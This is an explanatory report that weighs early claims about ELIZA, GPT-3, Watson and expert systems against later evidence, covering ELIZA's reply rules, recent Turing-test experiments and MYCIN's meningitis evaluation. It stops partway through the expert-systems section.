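# First Impressions of New AI Systems and How They Held Up: ELIZA, Expert Systems, Watson, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

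## What counts as a first impression, and when has a claim held up?

When a new artificial intelligence (AI) system appears, researchers, journalists, its makers and its first users put on record what it can do, what it cannot do and what it will change, often within days. This has happened several times since the 1960s, leaving dated judgments, many of which can now be checked against later events.

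This report covers five systems. ELIZA is a conversation program that ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *ELIZA* (1966), Joseph Weizenbaum described how it finds a keyword in what a person types and rebuilds the sentence as a reply, usually in the manner of a psychotherapist. Expert systems, which drew wide commercial interest in the early 1980s, apply if-then rules from human specialists to a narrow task such as diagnosing an infection. Watson is a question-answering system from IBM that beat two champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. GPT-3, which the company OpenAI presented in 2020, is a large language model, a neural network that has learned to predict text and that people can direct to many tasks with written instructions. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, lets people use a descendant of GPT-3 through a chat window. *The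 Limits of Computation* looks back to ELIZA to understand that choice of interface.

A first impression is a dated public judgment of a system, made within about a year of its debut and based on demonstrations, early use or first tests. A later assessment draws on more evidence, from systematic tests, use in the field, recovered records or comparison with better systems. A demonstration, or demo, shows the system on selected examples, which either its maker or a critic may have chosen. A capability is what a system can do reliably under stated conditions.

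The word "reliably" matters a good deal in that last definition. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) includes a small case study in which GPT-3 added 12345678 and 87654321 and correctly answered 99999999. When the testers dropped the last digit of the second number, the correct sum became 21111110, but GPT-3 still answered 99999999. A demo of the first sum alone would have suggested that GPT-3 could add eight-digit numbers, and a critic's demo of the second would have suggested that it couldn't add at all, although the same testers found it perfect on sums within 1,000.

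### Six kinds of early claim

People make at least six kinds of claim about a new system, and different evidence settles each.

The simplest first impressions are reports of what people saw the system do. Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. An honest witness is enough for such a report, though numbers help. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, describes a test in which a separate group of about 80 Americans for each model read short news articles and judged which ones a machine had written. The group that read GPT-3's articles was right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The group that read articles from a deliberately bad model was right 86% of the time.

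Other claims concern how a system works, or whether it understands anything. In the final round of the first *Jeopardy!* game, Watson answered "Toronto" to a clue about a U.S. city, when the right answer was Chicago. The New Atlantis (2011) attributed the error to the clue's wording, which contained nothing strongly associated with Chicago. An engineer with access to the program could check that explanation. The philosopher John Searle made a different kind of claim in a *Wall Street Journal* piece headlined "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'" (headline reproduced by Warthen in *Just FYI*). Searle compares the computer to a person who knows no Chinese and shuffles Chinese symbols by following an instruction book. If his argument is sound, it applies to any program, however well the program plays, so no later performance could count against it.

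Some first impressions are claims about what a system cannot do. These often come from critics, but they also come from a system's makers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reported that "none of the models can reverse the letters in a word." The test gave GPT-3 words spelled backwards, such as "stcejbo" for "objects". Even with examples to learn from, GPT-3 recovered fewer than one in two hundred.

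A transfer claim is a prediction that a system that does well at one task will also do well at another. On February 17, 2011, just after the quiz, IBM (2011) announced an agreement with Nuance Communications, a speech-recognition company, to bring Watson's technology into healthcare. IBM said a doctor could use it to search textbooks, earlier cases and journals, and confidently settle on the most likely diagnosis. Watson had shown that it could answer quiz clues, but its usefulness in diagnosis was still a prediction.

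In the same announcement, the two companies said they expected their first commercial products in 18 to 24 months. That is a forecast of how the system would spread, which is separate from whether it would work. Claims about jobs, schools or whole industries also belong in this category.

Finally, some first impressions are claims about the approach behind a system, which only later systems can test. Weizenbaum thought the ELIZA program itself limited how far its "understanding" could grow, whatever script a user gave it. ELIZA threw away nearly everything people typed. He thought an improved version would need to store some of it and show users the limits of its knowledge instead of hiding them.

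### The scoring rule

Each claim gets one of four verdicts: held, partly held, failed or still open. The verdict is based on the claim's own wording and date. A claim has partly held if one part came true and another did not, or if it was right over a narrower range than its author stated. It is still open if its deadline has not come, or if people disagree about what would settle it.

IBM's forecast shows why the wording matters. In February 2011, IBM forecast products "from the collaboration" with Nuance in 18 to 24 months, or between August 2012 and February 2013. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *IBM Watson Hard At Work* presented "the first commercial products based on Watson", and the partners were that New York cancer hospital and the insurer WellPoint. A generous reader could say the forecast held because health products came, but the first of them did not come from the collaboration with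 Nuance, so on its wording the forecast held partly at most. Whether Watson helped doctors make better diagnoses is the transfer claim, which needs a separate verdict.

### The system, the same system better used, and its successors

Most quarrels over old claims about AI turn on what "it" refers to. Suppose that a critic had written in the summer of 2020, of GPT-3, "It cannot do arithmetic." (The critic is invented. The test results are real.)

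GPT-3's answers depended heavily on how people asked. A tester could give it only the question, or could first put some worked examples in the prompt, the text the model responds to. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) compares the two approaches. Without examples, GPT-3 got 76.9% of two-digit additions right, 58.0% of two-digit subtractions and 34.2% of three-digit additions. With examples, it got every two-digit addition right and, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 80.2% of three-digit additions. It still failed on nine in ten five-digit additions and on most two-digit multiplications.

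GPT-3 itself was the same in both tests, and only the prompt differed. Both sets of results come from OpenAI's own researchers. Elicitation is the work of finding the instructions, examples or tools that bring out the best a system can do.

A successor is a later system built on the same approach. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four freely available language models from 2024 on simple addition and subtraction, without special training in arithmetic. The models scored between 98.5% and 100%. One of them, OLMo 2, has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), a twenty-fifth of GPT-3's 175 billion.

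| What "it" means | What the tests found | Verdict on "It cannot do arithmetic" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, given the bare question | Unreliable even on two-digit sums | Held |
| GPT-3, given worked examples first | Near perfect on two digits, good on three, poor on five and on multiplication | Partly held |
| Language models in general, successors included | 98.5% to 100% on simple addition and subtraction | Failed |

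The middle row applies here because saying that a system cannot do something is a claim about the system. If a better prompt brings the ability out a month later, the system had it all along and the critic missed it. The last row does not apply because the critic wrote about GPT-3. If the critic had written "language models will never do arithmetic", GPT-3's successors would count, and the claim would have failed badly.

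The rule also applies to enthusiasts. Someone who promised in 2020 that GPT-3 would do a firm's bookkeeping cannot cite a 2024 model as proof. OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT several times, so a remark about ChatGPT from December 2022 is about the model people were using then.

Claims about how a system works are hard to judge even when everyone agrees which system is meant. To find out whether GPT-3 was calculating or remembering, its makers searched its training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found only 17. They also noticed that its mistakes often looked like a failure to carry a 1, and concluded that it was attempting the computation. Three years later, the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reported that language models do markedly better on arithmetic when the numbers in the problem are common in text. The findings are compatible, since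 a model may never have seen a particular sum and still do better on it because its numbers were common in the training text. The first impression partly held, but "it calculates" now looks too simple, as does "it has memorized the answers".

### What can go wrong in the scoring

Hindsight can distort people's memories of what they once expected. Ken Jennings, one of the champions Watson beat, remarked after the match that a few years earlier he had not thought a computer could play at such a level. Greenemeier's *Paging Dr. Watson* quotes the remark from an IBM press release. The remark is good evidence that Jennings was surprised in February 2011, but it would be wrong to count it as a failed "cannot" claim, because he was recalling his earlier view when he already knew the result.

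The surviving record is also selective, because people repeat the boldest and funniest remarks. A sober judgment that turned out right may leave little trace. Repetition also changes the wording. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is widely quoted as saying "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet," but his *CV* gives a different version from around 1970, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." The change turned a remark about people who define humanity by its intelligence, and so must keep redefining intelligence, into a joke about a research field.

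Old documents can also be edited. Berry and Ciston (2024) compared several versions of the most famous conversation with ELIZA, in which the program asks whether coming here will help the user not to be unhappy. In a copy from March 1965, the user answers, "Perhaps I could learn to get along with father." In the 1966 paper, the answer is "I need some help, that much seems certain." Berry and Ciston found hand-edited records and think Weizenbaum probably drew on more than one conversation. So a dated document is better than a later retelling, but it can still be a demonstration in the sense given above.

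Vague wording can also make a claim impossible to test. In IBM's announcement, a radiologist at the University of Maryland believed that Watson had "the potential to usher in a new era" of personalized medicine. No event could contradict this, because a potential may go unrealized for any length of time. The lack of a refutation therefore doesn't count in the claim's favor. The forecast of 18 to 24 months in the same announcement could be shown wrong once that time had passed.

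### The ELIZA effect and the AI effect

Standards can also shift between the claim and the check, and two habits of mind push them in opposite directions.

The ELIZA effect is people's tendency to "read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols", especially words, that computers have strung together, as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described it in 1995 (quoted by Berry and Ciston). It is named after the reactions of ELIZA's users, including Weizenbaum's own secretary. Hofstadter also had more than naive users in mind. Moson's *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers* reproduces passages from his chapter that complain of uncritical publicity for research programs that seemed to rival Galileo and Kepler.

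In the AI effect, by contrast, people stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine does it or somebody explains the method. Weizenbaum described this in 1966, long before it had that name. He wrote that once an observer learns how a program works, its magic "crumbles away", and the observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf for intelligent things to the shelf for curios.

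Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, places the ELIZA effect and the AI effect at the two ends of one spectrum, because in both, people judge the machine against their intuitive sense of their own minds. That seems right. Krašovec also argues that the ELIZA effect prevails while machines are weak and the AI effect once they are strong. This is harder to accept, because Weizenbaum saw the AI effect in reactions to the weak programs of the 1960s, and Berry and Ciston find that Hofstadter's description of the ELIZA effect fits ChatGPT.

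Explaining away a machine's success is not always a mistake, either. Weizenbaum wrote the 1966 paper to cause "just such a reevaluation" of ELIZA, and the reevaluation was justified because the explanation showed that keeping up a conversation had been too easy a test. The mistake is to set a test, watch a machine pass it, and only then declare that the test never mattered. It is fair to object in advance. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025), the mathematician Alan Turing was content with chess as a first test of machine intelligence until critics dismissed the game as rule-bound. They did so in 1949, when no machine played it well.

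Gonçalves also argues that Turing expected experts to explain intelligence away. The main evidence is a 1948 report, in which Turing wrote that whether something seems intelligent depends on the observer's "state of mind and training" no less than on the thing itself. Two people might disagree about the same machine because one had found out the rules of its behavior. Two years later, Turing proposed a test in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He wanted average people as judges, and later added that they should not be experts on machines. On Gonçalves's reading, Turing wanted such judges because he thought experts were biased against the machine, and because a change in average people's views would mark a change in public opinion.

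The 1948 passage supports part of this. It says that a person who knows the rules feels little temptation to see intelligence. It leaves open whether that person is wrong, and in ELIZA's case that person was right. An expert who says "it only matches keywords" is making a claim about how the program works. To find out what the program can do, the expert has to test it like anyone else.

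## What did people think ELIZA could do, and what could it do?

An expert who dismissed ELIZA as keyword matching was right about how it worked. Weizenbaum published this method in January 1966, with the complete rules for the therapist persona, so a reader can still work out by hand why the program gave a particular reply.

### How ELIZA builds a reply

The user sat at a typewriter connected to an IBM computer at MIT, typed a sentence and pressed the return key twice. ELIZA then went through the sentence from left to right and looked up each word in its script, a list of keywords, each with its own rules for making a reply. The script was separate from the program, so loading a different one changed the conversation or even the language. The therapist's script was called DOCTOR. By 1966 there were also scripts in Welsh and German, and the largest script anyone had tried had about 50 keywords.

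ELIZA ranks some keywords above others. Weizenbaum's example is "I know everybody laughed at me," which contains the keywords "I" and "everybody". If ELIZA responded to "I", it would only repeat the sentence back. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who talk about everybody usually have someone specific in mind, so ELIZA can ask, "Who in particular are you thinking of?"

Once ELIZA has a keyword, it tries that keyword's decomposition rules, which are patterns for cutting a sentence into parts. One of them is (0 YOU 0 ME), where each 0 stands for any number of words. It cuts "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A reassembly rule then builds the reply. The rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) replaces the 3 with the third part, giving "What makes you think I hate you". The rules would treat any other word in place of "hate" the same way. Weizenbaum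 compared this to a foreigner with a good ear who understands only the words "I am" in a sentence but still asks a sympathetic question about the rest.

The paper's sample conversation includes the line "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." With the published script, ELIZA reaches the comma without finding a keyword, so it discards "Well". It then finds the keyword "my", changes it to "your", and changes "me" to "you". The first decomposition rule for "my" requires a family word such as "mother" or "brother" later in the sentence, and it fails because "boyfriend" is not on the list. The second rule accepts anything that contains "your", and its first reassembly rule is "your" plus whatever follows, so ELIZA prints "Your boyfriend made you come here." The reply sounds like a therapist thoughtfully repeating what a patient said, but ELIZA produced it by dropping one word and swapping two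 pronouns.

On the same turn, ELIZA also made a second reply and stored it for later, as it does whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword. It joined the stock opening "Does that have anything to do with the fact that" to the user's words about the boyfriend. Twelve turns later the user typed only "Bullies", a word the script has no rule for. ELIZA usually answers such input with a stock remark such as "Please go on", but when a counter inside the program is in the right state, it prints the oldest stored reply instead. The most impressive reply in the conversation, which asked whether the bullies had anything to do with the boyfriend, came from this fallback.

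The script also explains why the talk about the user's parents seems to develop. ELIZA has four replies for sentences with "my" and a family word, and it uses them in order before starting again. The first asks for more about the family, the second asks who else in the family does whatever the user has just described, the third repeats the family word, and the fourth asks what else comes to mind. In the sample conversation, five of the user's lines contain "my" and a word for a parent. One of them, "You are like my father in some ways," also contains the higher-ranking keyword "like", so ELIZA asks about the resemblance instead. The other four lines get the four replies in order.

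### What Weizenbaum thought he had made

Weizenbaum had already written about this kind of effect in February 1962, in a short article for the trade magazine *Datamation* titled "How to make a computer appear intelligent". *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) reprints its opening. The article describes a simple strategy for gomoku, a board game similar to Go, and Weizenbaum was pleased that a program using it could keep up "a wonderful illusion of spontaneity". He also made fun of the field. Anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program, he said, is trying to fool some observers for some time, and success is the percentage of observers fooled multiplied by the time they take to catch on. He added that programs "obviously have the highest IQ's" when they are so messy that even the people who wrote them have lost track of them.

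Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychiatrist, a setting in which observers would be slow to notice how little the program understood. A psychiatric interview is one of the few conversations in which one side can know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum saw that ELIZA's users made the same assumption and credited the program with background knowledge and insight that they had supplied themselves.

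Weizenbaum wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether someone can "draw valid conclusions" from what they hear, not whether they can keep a conversation going. A better program would notice if a man who had said he wasn't married later mentioned his wife, and would tentatively infer that he was divorced or a widower. ELIZA could do neither. Weizenbaum also worried about people who make important decisions based on computer output, since they too have to judge how far to believe a machine. ELIZA had shown how easily a program creates an illusion of understanding, and he warned that "a certain danger lurks there."

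Joseph Weizenbaum's own account of ELIZA has held up in full. It is perhaps the most accurate first impression of ELIZA on record, because he wrote the program and was the only person who knew exactly what was in it.

Shrager goes further, arguing that Weizenbaum never meant to build a chatbot. In Shrager's view, ELIZA was a platform for studying how people interpret a machine's replies, and DOCTOR was an example that came to dominate the project. Good evidence supports this. The title of the 1966 paper calls ELIZA a program "for the study of" communication between man and machine. In the paper, Weizenbaum sketches experiments on what makes a reply believable, and he planned more in an outline in his papers. But he also introduces ELIZA in the 1966 paper as a program that makes conversation with a computer possible, and he never ran the experiments himself. He probably wanted both a research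 platform and a conversational program, but finished only the second.

### How people reacted

In 1965, before the paper on ELIZA came out, the *Harvard Review* ran an article by A. Weil titled "Conversations with a Mechanical Psychiatrist", which Berry and Ciston list among their sources. Weil may not have meant the title seriously, but it presented a program that imitated a therapist's manner as a kind of therapist.

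The best-known reaction to ELIZA came from Weizenbaum's secretary. In a 1967 article, which Berry and Ciston quote, Weizenbaum recalled that she had watched him work on the program for a long time and one day asked to try it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," he wrote. After a few sentences she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He told much the same story in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, but drew a far larger lesson from it, that short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people."

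The two versions describe nearly the same events, and the secretary doesn't mistake ELIZA for a person in either. Her request for privacy doesn't show that she thought the program understood her, because someone typing about personal matters might well not want the boss to read them, whether a person or a program was replying. The story is good evidence that people would confide in a program they knew to be a program, but weak evidence that they were deluded about it. The claim of delusion came nine years after the 1967 version.

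Psychiatrists were more excited. In a 1972 interview with Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, Weizenbaum recalled that many in the Cambridge area had bombarded him with praise and urged him to develop ELIZA for psychiatric use. He called them "converts, instant converts." He was speaking some six years later and had come to dislike their enthusiasm, so we can't score the exact claims they made. It is still clear enough that they had seen a program keep up a conversation in the style of a therapist and took this as a reason to think it could help patients.

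In the same interview, Weizenbaum described a group at Massachusetts General Hospital, around the psychiatrist Gardner Quarton, as much more cautious, and said they helped him to "guard against the other guys". Quarton and two colleagues showed the same caution in two papers they published about the work in 1967. They valued ELIZA as a research tool because a program that always follows the same rules holds one side of a conversation steady, so that researchers can study the other side. They also warned that arguments over "the alleged intelligence of the computer" might distract people from this use. Shrager, who quotes both papers, thinks that is roughly what happened. The record supports him, since that line of research stopped within a few years and people are still arguing about whether computers are intelligent.

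Weizenbaum had hoped that explaining the program would end the argument, and had predicted that a reader would think "I could have written that". The explanation also made ELIZA easy to copy. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, read the paper, thought, "I bet I could write something to do that," and wrote his own version in the programming language Lisp. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) traces how this version spread over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, until most researchers knew ELIZA only as a Lisp program. In 1977 the magazine *Creative Computing* printed a version in BASIC, short enough for hobbyists to type into their first home computers, and hundreds of further copies followed. These copies reached people who had never read Weizenbaum's explanation.

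### What the archives changed

The copies also replaced the original. Weizenbaum published the script in 1966 but not the program's code, which hardly anyone saw for about half a century. In 2021 Shrager and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout among Weizenbaum's papers. Lane and colleagues typed in about 2,600 lines, wrote replacements for some missing functions, found a single-character error, and got ELIZA running on an emulation of the original computer on December 21, 2024. They reported the result in January 2025, saying that 96% of the code was original.

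The printout lacks several features that the 1966 paper describes, including the ability to drop one keyword and fall back on another. With the published script, it still reproduced the famous conversation except in two places. The team had to change "I'm depressed" to "I am depressed" because the contraction triggers one of the missing features, and the user's remark that ELIZA resembles their father produced a fragment of code instead of a reply. The program also crashes when someone types a number, as in "you are 999 today". Nobody knows whether the version in the paper did too.

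Berry and Ciston found hand-edited versions of the famous conversation, and the changes go beyond the line about getting along with "father". The user mentions her mother in two turns of the printed text, but not at all in the copy from March 1965. Even if Weizenbaum tidied up what the user typed, ELIZA's replies appear largely genuine, because they follow from the printed script and the recovered program gave nearly all of them in the rerun. The transcript should no longer count as the record of one real person's talk with a machine, but it remains a fair sample of what ELIZA could print when everything went well.

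The user's identity is just as uncertain, though it doesn't affect what the program could do. Weizenbaum never wrote that the "young lady" of the transcript was the secretary who asked for privacy, though later writers often assumed she was. Berry and Ciston think the young lady may be a composite of several users, or an invention. They are sure that the secretary existed, and in August 2024 they added that they believed they knew her name.

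ELIZA's recovered code contains a complete teaching mode, which Weizenbaum barely hinted at in his paper. A user could type a plus sign to stop the conversation, add or change rules, and then carry on talking to the altered program. In Lane and colleagues' example, the user teaches ELIZA to answer "hi", finds that "my" overrides the new rule when both words appear in a sentence, and fixes this by raising the rank of "hi".

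ELIZA also had scripts other than DOCTOR. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), who summarize their book *Inventing ELIZA* (2026), list one for teaching mathematics, one on a poem by Barry Spacks, a parody of Richard Nixon, and YAPYAP, which the Massachusetts General group used. They count at least five versions of ELIZA between 1965 and 1968 or later. The later versions could run several scripts at once, and teachers at MIT and Harvard used them with students. The source code of these later versions is still missing. Berry and colleagues conclude that ELIZA was a sophisticated platform and that people have confused it with DOCTOR, its best-known script.

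They are right about the confusion, and right that ELIZA could do more than its reputation suggests, but two qualifications seem fair. Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that the only serious scripts so far were the therapist ones, so people who judged ELIZA by DOCTOR that year had little else to judge it by. The extra abilities also made the program more useful to people who wrote scripts, but didn't bring it any closer to drawing conclusions from what a user typed. Weizenbaum later had to extend the program to get past its limits, which supports his view that they lay in the program and not in the script.

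### ELIZA as a baseline in modern Turing tests

Weizenbaum reported that some people were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He called this "a striking form of Turing's test" and asked what design would make it more rigorous. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, have since run three experiments that measure how often people mistake machines for humans. All three include a modern copy of ELIZA with the DOCTOR script, partly to check the judges. If the judges can't tell that ELIZA is a machine, it means little that they can't tell with a better system.

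*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) analyzed 4,730 games played on a public website. In each game, a player chatted with one partner for up to five minutes and then had to decide whether it was a human or a program. The players were volunteers, mostly from social media, and many played more than once. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used a stricter design. The researchers recruited 500 participants through the site Prolific, assigned their roles at random, gave each a single game, and preregistered their hypotheses. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) returned to Turing's original arrangement, in which the judge talks to a human and a machine at the same time and has to pick the human.

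| Partner | 2023: judged human | 2024: judged human | 2025: picked over a real human |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 22% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5, best prompt tried | 20% | 50% | – |
| GPT-4, best prompt tried | 49.7% | 54% | – |
| GPT-4o, no persona | – | – | 21% |
| LLaMa-3.1, with persona | – | – | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, with persona | – | – | 73% |
| Human | 66% | 67% | – |

The 2023 column shows ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, two points ahead of GPT-3.5, a descendant of GPT-3. People like to repeat this result, but the gap could easily be luck, because ELIZA played 171 games and GPT-3.5 with that prompt played 79. Among people playing their first game, GPT-3.5 scored higher, with 26% to ELIZA's 15%, although those figures come from only 19 and 39 games.

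GPT-3.5's score then rose to 50% in 2024, when Jones and Bergen used a version of the prompt that had worked best for GPT-4. Better elicitation may not explain the rise, because they had already tested GPT-3.5 with the earlier version of that prompt in 2023, and it scored 14% in 28 games. The participants and some details of the prompt both changed between the two experiments, so the results can't show which change caused the rise.

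ELIZA's score hardly changed across three experiments with different players and two formats, with between a fifth and a quarter of judges taking it for a person. Weizenbaum's report about "some" of his subjects therefore held up, if he meant about that many. The reasons may have changed, however. Jones and Bergen suggest that ELIZA did well partly because it lacks the habits people now associate with language models, such as giving long and helpful answers. Some judges decided it was human because it was "too bad" to be a current AI, a comparison nobody could have made in 1966.

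The 22% score is also a baseline for judging other results. Turing predicted in 1950 that by about the year 2000 a machine would fool an average judge 30% of the time after five minutes of questions, and later writers often treated 30% as the pass mark. DOCTOR, a script with a few dozen keywords, came within eight percentage points of that mark. On this evidence, a new system that fools a quarter of its users in a short chat has done about as well as DOCTOR.

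This is partly because judges in the 2024 experiment most often used their five minutes for small talk, the kind of conversation that Weizenbaum's rules handle best. Of the reasons judges gave for their verdicts, 43% concerned style, such as spelling and tone, and only 10% concerned knowledge or reasoning. The few judges who asked about logic or mathematics were right 78% of the time.

In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue from the same numbers that something is wrong with the test if nearly a quarter of judges pick ELIZA over a human. They object that players in the 2025 experiment switched between judging and answering, weren't checked on whether they understood the instructions, and got no bonus for a correct verdict. In their own experiment, judges who talked for two minutes to a small language model with a human persona identified it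 44% of the time. The success rate was 71% among judges who had five minutes, a human to compare it with, a quiz on the instructions and a bonus for a correct verdict. The groups were small, at 41 and 31 people, and so many things changed at once that the improvement can't be attributed to the extra time.

Careless judging probably explains part of ELIZA's score, but it can't explain GPT-4.5's. Judges who don't pay attention end up guessing, which pulls a result toward 50%, and judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person 73% of the time. They had a definite idea of what a human sounds like, and the model fitted it better than the person did.

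Longer conversations don't settle the matter either. Rahimov and colleagues cite an experiment without a time limit in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time, but UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that the models that pass Jones and Bergen's test in five-minute conversations also pass in 15-minute ones. Jones and Bergen have become more careful about the word "pass". In 2024 they called their results the first robust demonstration of a machine passing a two-player Turing test, and the published version of *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* qualifies that claim with "on some interpretations". The ELIZA line is still the most useful one in the table for judging a new system, because it shows how high a program can score without being able to follow what the other person is telling it.

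### Could a computer be a therapist?

The psychiatrists' hopes have to be tested differently, with a clinical trial, because a patient may enjoy a conversation without getting better. *An investigation of computer-assisted cognitive-behavior therapy in the treatment of depression* (Selmi, Klein and colleagues, 1982) reports that ELIZA never had such a trial and that Weizenbaum thought it would be unethical to attempt one. The claim that ELIZA could treat people was therefore never refuted, but it has gained no support since.

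A month after the ELIZA paper, *A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966) presented another program, this one intended for patients. Users could type whatever they liked, and the program would question them, rephrase what they had typed and sometimes interpret it, as a therapist might. Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had advised Weizenbaum on his earlier work, was concerned about the shortage of care. He argued in 1967 that herding thousands of patients into mental hospitals was dehumanizing, and that computers might give them back some individual treatment.

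The program didn't live up to Colby's hope for it. Selmi and colleagues, citing the 1966 paper itself, report that almost everyone who used it felt annoyed or frustrated, because it often failed to answer pertinent questions. The stories about ELIZA are very different, which suggests that the setting matters more than the software. A visitor trying out ELIZA at MIT wanted to see what it would do, whereas someone looking for help wants answers, which a program that only rephrases soon fails to provide.

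By 1982 Selmi and colleagues had given up on free conversation. Their program, MORTON, taught patients with mild or moderate depression to notice the thoughts that were making them feel worse. It mostly used multiple-choice questions because it couldn't interpret long answers in the patient's own words, but it could check whether a patient had understood the lesson. It also measured the patient's depression every week. The researchers planned to compare MORTON with a human therapist following a similar course, a kind of evidence the enthusiasts of the 1960s never had. They thought computers were unlikely ever to deliver psychotherapy in the form it then took, and expected packaged treatments for specific problems instead.

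Large language models have reopened the question, because they can respond to whatever a patient types. Modern therapy chatbots such as Therabot, which was tested in a 2025 trial, compose their sentences with a neural network and have no script like DOCTOR. Good results from such trials would support Colby's general idea that a computer can treat patients, but they wouldn't show that his 1966 program worked. They also wouldn't be evidence about ELIZA, which shares little with these systems except the chat format.

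## Did expert systems deliver what was said of them in the early 1980s?

Unlike ELIZA, expert systems could draw valid conclusions from what people typed if the subject was narrow. A physician could type a patient's symptoms and laboratory results into MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, and get back a list of likely infections and recommended drugs. By the early 1980s new companies were offering the same method to businesses, and the claims about it went well beyond medicine.

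### How a program reasons from rules

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds if-then rules about one subject. The inference engine is a general program that picks rules and applies them to a given case. Because the engine contains nothing about the subject, the Stanford researchers could remove MYCIN's medical rules and keep the engine, which they named EMYCIN, for use with rules about other subjects.

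The rules come from specialists, but they are usually written by a knowledge engineer, who interviews the specialists, drafts rules, runs the program on test cases, and goes back to the specialists when it gets one wrong. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, advised knowledge engineers to watch experts solve real problems and not just ask them how they do it. One of their examples is Pride, a Xerox program that helps engineers design the paper paths inside copiers. Before coding began, the notes on what the engineers knew ran to more than 20 closely typed pages, with over 100 pages of appendices.

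One of MYCIN's subjects was meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. In one test case, the patient had had a headache and other neurological symptoms for a week before coming to the hospital, a subtle clue that pointed to tuberculosis. A rule for such a clue might look like this (the wording and the number are invented):

> IF the patient has meningitis, AND the neurological symptoms have lasted at least seven days, THEN there is some evidence (0.4) that the cause is tuberculosis.

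MYCIN works backward from the conclusion. To find the cause of an infection, it searches for rules whose THEN part names a cause, such as this one, and then checks their conditions. Suppose it has already established that the patient has meningitis but has no record of how long the symptoms have lasted. If no other rule can supply the duration, MYCIN prompts the physician for it. When the physician types "7 days", both conditions are true, and MYCIN records tuberculosis as a possible cause with a certainty factor of 0.4.

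If a second rule, perhaps about the spinal fluid, supports tuberculosis with a factor of 0.5, MYCIN combines the two as 0.4 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7. Each new piece of evidence closes part of the remaining gap to 1. *Major Lessons from This Work* explains that, of the 120 organisms on MYCIN's list, rarely more than half a dozen have enough evidence behind them to need treatment. MYCIN then chooses drugs to cover those.

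The rule contains no explanation of how tuberculosis causes a headache. Bobrow and colleagues call MYCIN "shallow" because most of its chains of reasoning are short and it has no model of disease or health. Even MYCIN's builders were somewhat surprised that such a simple method could perform at an expert's level.

### MYCIN against the specialists

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested MYCIN on meningitis cases in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. They had already tested it on blood infections, with encouraging results, but that study was not blinded and the specialists had disagreed about the best treatment. For the meningitis study, a physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. Each case was written up as a summary of what the doctors knew before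 treatment began.

MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each prescribed treatment from these summaries. The eight people were five faculty specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. They could consult any books and had no time limit. The tenth prescription for each case was the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the ten prescriptions for each case. They saw the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, and did not know that a computer program had written one set. They wrote down their own treatment first, then marked each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable.

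| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" or better (of 80) | Cases in which most evaluators approved (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treating physicians | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

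MYCIN had the highest score, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, and the treating physicians won majority approval as often as MYCIN did. Yu and colleagues concluded that MYCIN "compares favorably" with the Stanford specialists, and their numbers support that, but ten cases are too few to show that it was better than the best of them.

MYCIN's winning score of 65% partly reflects disagreement among the evaluators. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the eight evaluators. The other four wanted a second drug as well and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. The treating physicians had often been cautious in the same way, giving two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN used fewer drugs and never missed a treatable cause.

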